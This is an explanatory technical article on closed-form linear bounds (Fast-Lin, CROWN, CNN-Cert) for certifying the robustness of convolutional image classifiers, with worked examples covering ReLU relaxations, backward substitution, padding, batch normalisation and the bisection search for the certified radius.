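# Closed-form linear bounds for convolutional networks with pooling, residual connections and batch normalisation

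## What is being bounded, and why not compute it exactly?

Neural network verification means proving statements about how a network behaves on every input in some region, whereas testing checks one input at a time. Much of the work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, passes it through a sequence of layers and produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Computing the scores for one input is called a forward pass. Small changes to the pixels, often too slight for a person to see, can switch the prediction to another class. Verification tries to prove that no small change to a given image can do this.

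One way to do this is to bound the scores above and below by two linear functions of the input that hold for every image in the region, and to compute those functions layer by layer from explicit formulas. Three papers developed this idea. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin for fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes all the values of the previous layer as input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalised it as CROWN. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended it to convolutional networks, which most people used for images at the time.

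### The smallest change that matters

The given image is x₀ and its predicted class is c. The region is the ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀, the set of inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε. The value of p determines how a change is measured. Under ℓ∞ no pixel may change by more than ε, ℓ2 is Euclidean distance, and ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes over all pixels. The question is whether the score f_c(x) stays above f_t(x) for every other class t and every x in the ball.

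The minimum adversarial distortion, which Boopathy and colleagues write ρ_min, is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. For most networks nobody can compute it exactly, but it can be bounded from both sides. An attack searches for a misclassified input, and the distance to any it finds is an upper bound on ρ_min. A proof gives a lower bound, the certified radius, within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. For a very small handwritten-digit network (two layers, 20 nodes), where ρ_min can be computed exactly, Boopathy and colleagues report average ℓ∞ distances of 0.0371 for their certificate, 0.0830 for the true minimum and 0.0871 for the best attack. The attack's average was therefore about 5% above the true minimum, and the certificate's was a bit less than half of it.

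CLEVER, a statistical score, estimates ρ_min directly, but it can't serve as a guarantee because the estimate can be too high. In the same paper's results for a small residual network, the average CLEVER score under ℓ2 was 0.70, although attacks succeeded at an average distance of 0.29. On at least some images, then, the score was larger than the distance to a known misclassified image. CLEVER may still work well for ranking networks.

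Bounding methods use bisection to search for the certified radius, the largest ε at which they can prove the prediction safe. For a fixed ε, they compute a lower bound on f_c and an upper bound on f_t over the ball. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound for every t, the prediction is safe at that ε and the search moves to a larger ε. Otherwise, it moves to a smaller one. These methods can't solve for ε directly because the bounds inside the network also depend on ε.

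### Why exact computation is hard

The main obstacle is the activation function, the nonlinear step after each layer's weighted sums. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activations, the whole network would be a single affine map (a linear function plus a constant). *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the standard verification questions for such a map are linear programs, solvable in polynomial time.

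Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on inputs and outputs. To check robustness, one uses constraints that describe a misclassified input in the ball, and the network is robust if no input meets them. A polynomial-time algorithm for every instance would prove that P = NP, which hardly anyone expects.

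Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of n clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations by "or", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A negated variable is 1 − x, which a layer computes directly. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU is enough:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

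This equals 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the clause outputs reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. An algorithm that quickly decides whether the network's output can reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Real inputs range over the whole interval [0, 1], so the construction must force each one to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues compute max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) for a small δ and require the result to lie between 0 and δ. As printed, this doesn't work, because x = 0.5 gives 0 and passes. Requiring the result to equal δ fixes this, since only x = 0 and x = 1 then qualify. NP-completeness also requires a proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues use the satisfying input as the certificate, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this fails without an argument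 that the input has a short description. Its proof rewrites the network as a linear program with extra ReLU equations. Once someone guesses which side of zero each ReLU's input is on, an ordinary linear program remains.

Exact computation is slow because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the naive method solves one linear program for each. Katz and colleagues found ways to avoid most of the splitting into cases, and verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. According to Weng and colleagues, a single data point on a network of that size can still take a few hours. The networks in the CNN-Cert experiments are much larger, and the smallest convolutional one has 8,680 hidden neurons.

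Exact verification remains hard with smooth activations. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification with analytic activations as ∃ℝ-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

Approximating the answer to within a known error is also hard in general. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A fast method can therefore give correct bounds, but it cannot guarantee that they are close to the true values on every network.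 All of these are worst-case results, and trained networks need not be the worst case, so how close the bounds come in practice has to be measured.

### What a sound but incomplete method gives up

A verifier is sound if the prediction is constant within every radius it certifies. A sound verifier is also complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with either a proof or a real counterexample. Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert are sound but incomplete. They replace the network with a simpler object that encloses it, so if the enclosure is safe, the network is too. If the enclosure is unsafe, the verifier can't tell whether the network is safe, because the unsafe values may be ones the network never produces. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) call this result "unknown" in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*.

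An incomplete verifier runs in polynomial time, but when it fails to certify a network, it cannot tell whether the network is fragile or the bound is loose. Complete verifiers often run a fast incomplete one during their search to discard cases. According to Le and colleagues, current tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, which are far larger than a network of 300 neurons.

### The layers, and which of them cause trouble

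A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position, so each output depends only on a small patch of the input and all positions share weights. A neuron's pre-activation is the value it receives before its activation is applied. Max-pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. After training, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each value, divides by a stored spread, and then scales and shifts the result by learned constants.

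Convolution, residual addition and batch normalisation at test time are all affine, and a linear bound can pass through an affine operation without loss. The difficulty comes from the activations and max-pooling, which are closely related. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network with three ReLUs that computes the maximum of two numbers, using max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂.

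### Interval propagation and the dependence it loses

The sound method that needs the least computation keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and computes them layer by layer. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses each input's lower limit where the weight is positive and its upper limit where the weight is negative. It does the reverse to get the upper limit. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method only has to apply it to both limits.

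Each step is correct and, taken alone, as tight as an interval can be, but the combined bounds can be loose because interval propagation doesn't track how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both carry the value x, which ranges over [−1, 1], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is 0 for every input. Interval propagation keeps only the range [−1, 1] for each neuron, so it must allow for the first being 1 while the second is −1, and it gives [−2, 2]. In a real network nearly all neurons depend on the same pixels, and this happens at every layer. Le and colleagues describe the resulting bounds on deep networks as often vacuous.

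Linear functions record how each neuron depends on x. If the method stores 1·x for both neurons, subtracting one from the other gives 0·x and the slack disappears. At the end of the network, bounding f_c and f_t separately and then comparing the bounds repeats the x − x mistake on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that this can be avoided by first subtracting the last-layer weights of class t from those of class c, then bounding the difference as a single output.

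### Two lines around an activation

To carry linear functions through an activation σ, the method needs a linear relaxation, a pair of lines that enclose σ over the range its input can take. CROWN and CNN-Cert write it as

α_L(y + β_L) ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U(y + β_U) for all y in [l, u],

where y is the pre-activation and l and u are lower and upper limits on it, which the method must already have. These limits are the intermediate bounds. (The form is slightly awkward for a nearly flat line, where α is close to 0 and β blows up; Zhang and colleagues advise computing the product αβ directly.)

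If a ReLU neuron has l ≥ 0, it is always active, so σ(y) = y and both lines can be y. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and both lines are 0. The lines are exact in both cases. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation.

Its upper line follows from the shape of the function. ReLU is convex, so the chord between two points of its graph lies on or above it. The end points over [l, u] are (l, 0) and (u, u), and the line through them has slope u/(u − l):

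σ(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

This is the best single upper line because no other upper line can be lower at either end. In the general notation, α_U = u/(u − l) and β_U = −l.

Any line αy through the origin with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 is a sound lower bound on the ReLU, because αy ≤ y for y ≥ 0 and αy ≤ 0 for y < 0. The methods differ in which α they pick.

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, α = u/(u − l), so the two lines are parallel. CROWN allows different slopes and sets α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, separately for each neuron. The reason is area. Between the line αy and the ReLU lie two triangles, one on each side of zero, with total area

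½(α l² + (1 − α) u²)

This expression is linear in α, so it is smallest at either α = 0 or α = 1, depending on whether u or |l| is larger. For l = −1 and u = 3, Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 leaves an area of 1.5 between its lower bound and the ReLU, while CROWN uses α = 1 and leaves 0.5. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this change increased the certified radii by up to 26% and generally took less than twice the computing time.

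A smaller area at each neuron doesn't always mean a tighter output, however. The sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, and over [−1, 1] interval propagation bounds it by [0, 2]. The two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, add up to 1, and the lower lines cancel to 0 for any shared slope α, so the linear bound is [0, 1], which is the true range. The difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, and its linear upper bound is (x + 1)/2 + αx, whose maximum on [−1, 1] is 1 + α. Slopes of 0, ½ and 1 all leave the same area at each neuron here, but they give different maxima. With α = 0 the maximum is 1, the true value. With Fast-Lin's slope of ½ it is 1.5, and with α = 1, which CROWN uses when u = |l|, it is 2. Interval propagation, supposedly the cruder method, also gives 1.

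CROWN's rule for choosing slopes is a heuristic that works well on average, but the best slope for a neuron depends on what the later layers do with its output. Some verifiers therefore tune the slopes by gradient descent.

The sigmoid and tanh functions are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the range [l, u] is entirely positive, any tangent line is a valid upper bound and the chord between the end points is a valid lower bound. If the range is entirely negative, the chord is the upper bound and any tangent line is a lower bound. When the range straddles zero, CROWN draws the upper line through the left end point and tangent to the curve at some d ≥ 0, and the lower line through the right end point and tangent at some d ≤ 0. If a tangent point would fall outside the range, CROWN uses the chord instead. A more recent method, from *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear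 Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026), fixes the slope first and then shifts the line until it no longer crosses the curve. This method also covers newer activations such as GELU and Swish.

### What "closed form" means

The relaxations need l and u, which come from bounds on earlier layers, so the bounds are computed layer by layer from the input. The first layer's pre-activations are affine in the input, so their extreme values over an ℓp ball have a formula. These values give l and u for the first activations, which determine the lines that bound them. Those lines give linear bounds on the second layer's pre-activations, and the process repeats up to the output. Each bound is an explicit expression in earlier bounds that uses only products, sums, sign checks and a norm, so no step needs an optimisation solver. S-shaped activations are a slight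 exception because CROWN finds the touching point d by binary search, but this is a search for one number on one curve and doesn't involve the rest of the network.

The alternative is to give the relaxed network to a linear programming solver. Kern and colleagues note that if each activation has exactly two bounding lines, substitution by formula reaches the same bound under mild conditions, with far less computation. A solver can get a tighter bound only with a richer relaxation. For an unstable ReLU, it can impose the lower lines 0 and y at the same time, whereas a closed-form method must use a single α.

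Fast-Lin and CROWN give their formulas in terms of weight matrices. Before CNN-Cert, applying such methods to image networks usually meant rewriting each convolution as a matrix filled mostly with zeros. CNN-Cert, by Boopathy and colleagues, works directly with the convolution filters.

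## How do the bounds of single layers combine into one convolution-shaped bound?

A pair of lines encloses one activation, but a class score depends on thousands of activations. CNN-Cert combines the lines by starting at the score and working back towards the image. At each step it replaces a layer's output with a linear function of the layer before, until the bound depends only on the pixels. After every step the bound has the same form as a convolutional layer, so one pair of formulas is enough for a network of any depth.

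### One activation layer and one convolution

An image network stores its values on a grid, with several numbers at each position, one per channel. In a colour photograph the channels are red, green and blue. Inside the network, each filter produces one channel. Let Φʳ(t, z) be the output of filter z at position t in the r-th convolution, before any activation. The layer computes

Φʳ(t, z) = Σ W(z; i, k) · σ(Φʳ⁻¹(t + i, k)) + b(z)

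The sum runs over the offsets i within the filter's kernel (its small grid of weights) and over the channels k of the previous layer, and b(z) is the filter's bias. The short form is Φʳ = Wʳ * σ(Φʳ⁻¹) + bʳ, where * is convolution.

To bound this from above, replace every σ with one of its two lines. The sign of the weight decides which one. Take 2σ(a) − 3σ(b). The expression is largest when σ(a) is large and σ(b) is small, so a safe upper bound uses the upper line for σ(a) and the lower line for σ(b). In general, positive weights take the upper line and negative weights take the lower line. Write W⁺ for the kernel with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for the kernel with its positive entries set to zero. Then

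Φʳ(t, z) ≤ Σ [W⁺ · α_U(Φʳ⁻¹ + β_U) + W⁻ · α_L(Φʳ⁻¹ + β_L)] + b(z)

where Φʳ⁻¹ and all the α and β belong to the neuron at (t + i, k). Collecting the terms that multiply Φʳ⁻¹ gives the coefficient tensor A_U, and the rest gives the offset B_U:

A_U(t, z; i, k) = W⁺(z; i, k) · α_U(t + i, k) + W⁻(z; i, k) · α_L(t + i, k)

B_U(t, z) = Σ [W⁺ · α_U β_U + W⁻ · α_L β_L] + b(z)

So Φʳ ≤ A_U * Φʳ⁻¹ + B_U. The lower bound has the same formulas with U and L swapped. (In the appendix where Boopathy and colleagues derive the offset, the printed formula leaves out the bias b. Their main table includes it, and the bound is wrong without it.)

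This argument does not require σ to increase with its input or the lines to slope upwards. Zhang and colleagues assume non-negative slopes to simplify the exposition, but note that their theorem extends to negative ones.

The difference between the upper and lower bounds shows how much precision this step can lose. It is the sum over neurons of the gap between each neuron's two lines, multiplied by |W|. Because of the absolute value, the errors of different neurons never offset each other. With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, the gap at an unstable ReLU is −ul/(u − l) whatever the neuron's actual value. Parallel lines also make A_U and A_L equal, so both bounds share one coefficient tensor and differ only in their offsets. CROWN's two lines generally have different slopes, so it has to carry two tensors.

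### Going back one more layer

The bound still contains Φʳ⁻¹. If that is the output of another convolution, it equals Wʳ⁻¹ * σ(Φʳ⁻²) + bʳ⁻¹, and inserting this gives

Φʳ ≤ (A_U * Wʳ⁻¹) * σ(Φʳ⁻²) + (A_U * bʳ⁻¹ + B_U)

This step loses nothing, because it inserts an equation. The right-hand side is again a kernel applied to activations, plus a constant. It looks just like the layer at the start, with A_U * Wʳ⁻¹ in the place of the weights and the second bracket in the place of the bias. The rule for choosing lines therefore applies again, after which the method inserts the next convolution, and so on down to the image x:

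A_L⁰ * x + B_L⁰ ≤ Φᵐ(x) ≤ A_U⁰ * x + B_U⁰

This is backward substitution. All the slack comes from the steps that replace activations with lines.

From the second round on, the signs of the composed coefficients A_U * Wʳ⁻¹ replace those of the original weights in determining whether each neuron contributes its upper or lower line. A neuron usually affects the output along many paths, some raising it and others lowering it. Its composed coefficient sums the contributions of these paths, each scaled by the slopes along the way. The same neuron can therefore contribute its upper line to the bound on one output and its lower line to the bound on another.

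*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) also describes forward propagation, which writes each neuron's bounds as functions of the input and carries them up layer by layer. This method has to choose the lines that bound each ReLU before it uses the later weights. For example, let a = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], let the next layer make two copies of a, and let the layer after that subtract one copy from the other. The copies are never negative, so applying a ReLU to them changes nothing, and the result is always 0. Forward propagation with Fast-Lin's lines bounds the first copy above by (x + 1)/2 and the second below by x/2, which gives an upper bound of ½ on the difference. Backward substitution computes the coefficient on a as 1 − 1 = 0 before it needs a line for a, so its bound is 0.

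The repetition depends on linear bounds, because a linear function of linear functions is still linear. With curved bounds, the form changes at every step. Zhang and colleagues tried quadratic bounds on the activations. Unwrapping one layer then gives a quadratic function of the layer before, and maximising it over the ball is in general a non-convex problem. They could make the problem convex by using a quadratic bound on only one side of each activation, but they still had to solve it iteratively, by projected gradient descent. Their reported results with quadratic bounds are for two-layer networks.

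### An example with three inputs

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer has the kernel (1, −1) and no bias, so it produces

y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂ − x₃.

A ReLU follows, and a second layer with the kernel (1, 1) then adds its two outputs. The network's output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃).

Its true maximum is 2. If both ReLUs are active, the output is x₁ − x₃, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the output is a difference of two inputs, which is also at most 2.

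Interval propagation gives the range [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, so each ReLU lies in [0, 2] and the sum is at most 4. The sum cannot actually reach 4, because x₂ would have to be −1 in the first difference and +1 in the second.

For the linear bound, l = −2 and u = 2 at both neurons, so the upper line is ½(y + 2). Both weights in the second kernel are positive, so both neurons take this line:

output ≤ ½(y₁ + 2) + ½(y₂ + 2) = ½y₁ + ½y₂ + 2

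In the notation above, A_U is the kernel (½, ½) and B_U is 2. Now insert the first convolution. The coefficient ½ on y₁ contributes (½, −½, 0) to the three inputs, and the coefficient ½ on y₂ contributes (0, ½, −½). Their sum is the composed kernel (½, 0, −½), so

output ≤ 0.5·x₁ − 0.5·x₃ + 2

The middle input cancels because it lowers the first neuron exactly as much as it raises the second, and the linear bound preserves this relationship. The bound is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₃ = −1, where it equals 3.

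The remaining gap between 3 and 2 arises because the upper line equals the ReLU only at the ends of its range, −2 and 2. When x₁ = 1 and x₃ = −1, y₁ and y₂ are both non-negative and add up to 2, so the true output is 2 for any x₂. If y₁ = 2, for example, then y₂ = 0, where the line gives 1 and the ReLU gives 0.

On the lower side, the linear bound does worse than interval propagation, which finds the true minimum of 0. A lower line αy at both neurons gives α(x₁ − x₃), whose minimum is −2α, so the linear bound matches interval propagation only when α = 0. Fast-Lin's slope of ½ gives −1, and CROWN, which takes α = 1 when u = |l|, gives −2.

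### What "convolution-shaped" means

An ordinary convolution is sparse and uses the same weights at every position. The coefficient tensor A is also sparse, but its coefficients can differ between positions.

In the formula for A_U, the weights depend only on the offset i, but the slopes α_U(t + i, k) also depend on the position t, because each neuron has its own range [l, u]. A neuron in a dark corner of an image may always be inactive, with slope 0, while a neuron near an edge with the same weights may be unstable. So A has a separate kernel at each position, and no single filter could produce the bound, although Boopathy and colleagues still write it with the convolution symbol.

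The same two small layers show this. Slide them along a longer row of inputs, let each input vary by ½, and look at a window where the given values are 0, 0, 0. Both neurons have the range [−1, 1], the slopes are ½ and the composed kernel is (½, 0, −½), as before. In another window, where the given values are 1, 0, 0, the first difference lies in [0, 2] and the second in [−1, 1]. The first neuron is now always active and has slope 1, while the second keeps its slope of ½. The composed kernel there is

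(1, −1, 0) + (0, ½, −½) = (1, −½, −½)

The middle input no longer cancels completely, because the two neurons pass on its effect with different slopes.

The network with 8,680 hidden neurons in Boopathy and colleagues' experiments takes 28 × 28 images and has three hidden layers of 26 × 26, 24 × 24 and 22 × 22 positions, each with five channels and 3 × 3 filters. The second convolution has 225 weights, but its coefficient tensor needs 45 numbers for each of the layer's 2,880 outputs, or 129,600 in total. A full matrix for the layer would have about 9.7 million entries, nearly all of them zero.

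The kernels grow as the substitution moves back through the layers. A neuron in the third hidden layer depends on a 7 × 7 patch of the image, which is 49 of the 784 pixels. If the last layer is fully connected, as is usual in classifiers, it acts as a convolution whose kernel covers all 22 × 22 positions, so the composed kernel for a class score covers the whole image and the final bound is not sparse. Sparsity still helps in computing the lower and upper limits that the method needs to relax the hidden neurons' activations, and there are thousands of these neurons but only ten class scores.

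### Stride and padding

Many convolutions skip positions by moving the filter s steps at a time, where s is the stride. Many also pad the input with a border of zeros so that the filter can reach the edges. In one dimension, with p zeros on each side and a kernel of size k, output position t reads the input positions s·t + i − p for i = 0, …, k − 1. Boopathy and colleagues use this index in their formulas for general strides and padding, and it also determines the shape of a composed kernel.

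Let the earlier layer have size k₁, stride s₁ and padding p₁, and the later one k₂, s₂ and p₂. Position t of the later layer reads position s₂t + i − p₂ of the earlier one, which in turn reads

s₁(s₂t + i − p₂) + j − p₁ = s₁s₂·t + (s₁i + j) − (p₁ + s₁p₂)

This is the index of a single convolution. Its stride is s₁s₂, its padding is p₁ + s₁p₂, and its offsets s₁i + j run from 0 to s₁(k₂ − 1) + k₁ − 1, so its size is

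k₁ + (k₂ − 1)s₁

The coefficient at each offset m is the sum of A(i)·W(j) over all pairs with s₁i + j = m. Two kernels of size 3 compose to size 5 if both strides are 1, and to size 7 with an overall stride of 4 if both are 2. The difference grows quickly with depth. Five layers of size-3 kernels reach 11 positions if every stride is 1, and 63 if every stride is 2.

Padding in a hidden layer needs care because the index formula assigns coefficients to the padded zeros, even though they are constants that no neuron computes. These coefficients have no effect while they multiply zeros, but the next substitution replaces every value in the layer with the convolution assumed to have produced it. For a padded position, this would evaluate the earlier filter outside its grid, where it may still overlap real inputs and would in any case add its bias.

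Suppose the earlier filter is (1, 1, 1) with padding 1 and bias −2. One step off the left edge, it covers two padding zeros and the first input, so it would give x₁ − 2. If the upper bound has a leftover coefficient of 1 there and both lines have slope 1, the substitution adds x₁ − 2 to the bound. For x₁ near zero, this lowers the bound by about 2, which may put it below the true output and make it unsound. The coefficients on padded positions, and the offsets of any lines assigned to them, must therefore be set to zero before each substitution.

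A leftover coefficient is less harmful at the image itself. It multiplies a zero in x₀, so it doesn't change the value at the centre of the ball, but it does enter the norm in the next formula, as though an attacker could change a pixel that doesn't exist. The bound remains sound but is looser than necessary.

### From a linear function to a number

Substitution ends with a linear function of the image, and the remaining task is to find its extreme values over the ball. Consider one output, and let a be its coefficients written out as a vector. Any input in the ball is x₀ + δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, so the upper function equals

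a·x₀ + B + a·δ

and only the last term varies. Hölder's inequality states that a·δ ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, so a·δ is at most ε‖a‖_q. Some δ in the ball always reaches this value. This gives the two limits in the form that Boopathy and colleagues use:

upper limit = A_U⁰ * x₀ + B_U⁰ + ε‖A_U⁰‖_q

lower limit = A_L⁰ * x₀ + B_L⁰ − ε‖A_L⁰‖_q

The worst change to the image depends on p. Under ℓ∞, every pixel can change by up to ε, so the worst case shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of its coefficient's sign, and the total is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients (q = 1). Under ℓ2, the worst change points along a, and q = 2. Under ℓ1, the worst case puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest absolute coefficient, so the total is ε times that coefficient's absolute value (q = ∞). With coefficients 3 and −4 and ε = 0.1, the totals under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 are 0.7, 0.5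 and 0.4.

In the three-input example, x₀ = 0, ε = 1 and p = ∞. The absolute coefficients ½, 0 and ½ sum to 1, so the bound is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

This step, concretisation, is exact for the linear function it receives, but it discards information. Two outputs may reach their upper limits at different images, and those images can't be identified from the pair of numbers. Interval propagation loses information this way at every layer. Concretising only once, at the end of the substitution, avoids most of that loss.

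### Where the intermediate bounds come from

CNN-Cert computes the bounds l and u for the hidden neurons with the same procedure, treating each layer in turn as the network's output. For each layer, it substitutes backwards to the image and concretises the bounds there.

Weng and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin can save the product of a layer's weights and slopes and reuse it when bounding the next layer. This works because Fast-Lin's upper and lower lines are parallel, so the slope is the same whichever line the sign rule selects. With CROWN's slopes, the product depends on the signs of the composed coefficients, which can differ between outputs.

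Interval propagation is a cheaper source of intermediate bounds. Marzari and colleagues describe this variant and give a small fully connected network on which one can compare the results. The inputs are x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and there are no biases:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂

y₁ = 4·ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂) and y₂ = 2·ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

output = −2·ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂)

Interval propagation gives bounds of [−5, 7] for z₁, [−10, 18] for z₂, [−36, 28] for y₁, [0, 32] for y₂ and [−56, 32] for the output. Marzari and colleagues also used a mixed-integer solver to compute the exact output range, which is [−33, 18.89].

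For a lower bound by substitution, take those intervals as the intermediate bounds and set every free lower slope to 0, as they do. ReLU(y₁) has a negative coefficient, so it takes its upper line, (28/64)(y₁ + 36). Since y₂ is never negative, its ReLU is exact. This gives

output ≥ −0.875·y₁ + y₂ − 31.5

Inserting the formulas for y₁ and y₂ leads to

output ≥ −1.5·ReLU(z₁) + 2.75·ReLU(z₂) − 31.5

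The sign rule now applies to these composed coefficients. ReLU(z₁) takes its upper line, (7/12)(z₁ + 5), and ReLU(z₂) takes its lower line, which is 0. The result is

output ≥ −1.75·x₁ − 0.875·x₂ − 35.875

whose minimum, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, is −42. The same procedure for the upper side gives about 24.3. So substitution narrows the range from [−56, 32] to [−42, 24.3], compared with a true range of [−33, 18.89], even though interval propagation supplied the intermediate bounds.

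Computing the intermediate bounds by substitution as well does not always tighten them. With slopes of 0, substitution gives the same limits for y₁ as interval propagation. CROWN's rule sets both free slopes to 1, because 7 > 5 and 18 > 10, and the limits for y₁ widen to [−40, 38.7]. Both intervals are sound, so a verifier that computes both can keep the tighter limit on each side.

### Finding the certified radius

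The upper limit depends on ε through the term ε‖A_U⁰‖_q and also through A and B, because ε changes the intermediate bounds and the lines that depend on them. The limit is therefore generally not linear in ε.

A single ReLU already shows this. Let its input be 1 at the centre of the ball and vary by up to ε. As long as ε ≤ 1, the neuron is always active and the lower limit is 1 − ε. Beyond that it is unstable, Fast-Lin's slope is (1 + ε)/(2ε), and the lower limit becomes

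(1 − ε²)/(2ε)

At ε = 2 this is −0.75, whereas the straight line 1 − ε gives −1. In a deep network such effects compound, and nobody has a usable formula for the ε at which the margin between two classes reaches zero.

Because the intermediate bounds depend on ε, the method searches for the certified radius by bisection and recomputes all of these bounds for each trial value. Fifteen halvings shrink the search interval by a factor of about 33,000. The radius certified against every other class is the smallest of the radii found for the individual classes.

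The search is unnecessary for the three-input network with x₀ = 0, because every bound is proportional to ε. The linear bound on the output is 3ε, interval propagation gives 4ε, and the true maximum is 2ε. If the decision holds as long as the output stays below 1, the linear bound certifies every radius below 1/3 and interval propagation certifies every radius below 1/4, while the decision actually holds for every radius below 1/2.

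Bisection assumes that proofs succeed up to some radius and fail beyond it, which the bounds do not guarantee. In deeper layers, the midpoint of [l, u] can shift as ε grows, switching CROWN's lower slope between 0 and 1, so the computed margin may jump. Certificates remain valid because a successful proof at some ε also covers every smaller ball. At worst, the search misses a larger radius that would also have passed.

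### The same bounds as Fast-Lin and CROWN

A convolution can be written as a matrix whose entries are mostly zero. If CROWN uses these matrices and the same activation lines as CNN-Cert, it computes the same products and sums, apart from multiplications by zero, so the bounds must agree. Boopathy and colleagues accordingly describe Fast-Lin and CROWN as special cases of their framework.

Their measurements agree with this. On an eight-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits, they compared the average certified radii of the two methods for five choices of activation and lines:

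| Activation | ℓ∞, CROWN | ℓ∞, CNN-Cert | ℓ2, CROWN | ℓ2, CNN-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, parallel lines | 0.0203 | 0.0203 | 0.0734 | 0.0735 |
| ReLU, adaptive slopes | 0.0237 | 0.0237 | 0.0877 | 0.0877 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0827 | 0.0841 | 0.3381 | 0.3441 |
| Tanh | 0.0051 | 0.0124 | 0.0215 | 0.0735 |
| Arctan | 0.0067 | 0.0109 | 0.0364 | 0.0677 |

For ReLU the radii differ by at most one unit in the last digit. On a four-layer network, CNN-Cert with parallel lines certifies an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0406, the same as Fast-Lin, and adaptive slopes raise it to about 0.049. Boopathy and colleagues report this 21% increase as an improvement over Fast-Lin, but it comes entirely from CROWN's choice of slopes. Rewriting the bound as a convolution makes it faster to compute without changing its value.

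Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin's procedure matches one that Wong and Kolter derived in 2018 from the dual of a linear program, for a particular choice of the dual variables.

The large differences in the table are for tanh and arctan. On tanh, CNN-Cert's radius is about 2.4 times CROWN's under ℓ∞ and 3.4 times under ℓ2. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to CNN-Cert's more accurate lines around the activation and state that the two methods return the same certificate if they use the same lines. The lines can differ because the rules for S-shaped functions often allow a choice of where a tangent touches the curve, and that choice affects all the layers that follow. CROWN could adopt the better lines without changing its substitution.

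## Why do batch normalisation and average pooling pass through exactly?

After training, batch normalisation and average pooling are both affine, so backward substitution can insert them as equations, as it does with convolutions. Batch normalisation can still change how well a network can be certified, and it isn't affine during training.

### A scale and a shift for each channel

Batch normalisation holds four numbers per channel. The mean μ and the variance σ² are running averages from training, and the scale γ and the shift β are learned. (This σ² has nothing to do with the activation σ, nor this β with the offsets of the bounding lines.) In a forward pass after training all four are constants, and the layer turns a value y into

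γ(y − μ)/√(σ² + ε_bn) + β

Here ε_bn is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It is unrelated to the radius ε of the ball. Multiplying out gives s·y + d, where

s = γ/√(σ² + ε_bn) and d = β − sμ

Boopathy and colleagues use s as the coefficient and d as the offset of both the upper and the lower bound, so the two bounds are identical. If a bound has coefficient A on the layer's output, substituting the equation changes the coefficient to A·s and adds A·d to the offset. For example, with γ = 2, μ = 3, β = 1 and √(σ² + ε_bn) = 4, s is 0.5 and d is −0.5, so 4 times the output becomes 2y − 2.

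Training can leave γ negative, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Backward substitution needs no special rule for this, because the sign of the composed coefficient, here A·s, already determines which line it uses. But interval propagation has to swap its limits. If s = −2, d = 1 and y lies in [−1, 3], the output lies in [−5, 3]. Without the swap, the lower limit would be 3 and the upper limit −5. Boopathy and colleagues describe the layer as "simply scaling and shifting on both upper bounds and lower bounds", which for intervals is true only when γ isn't negative.

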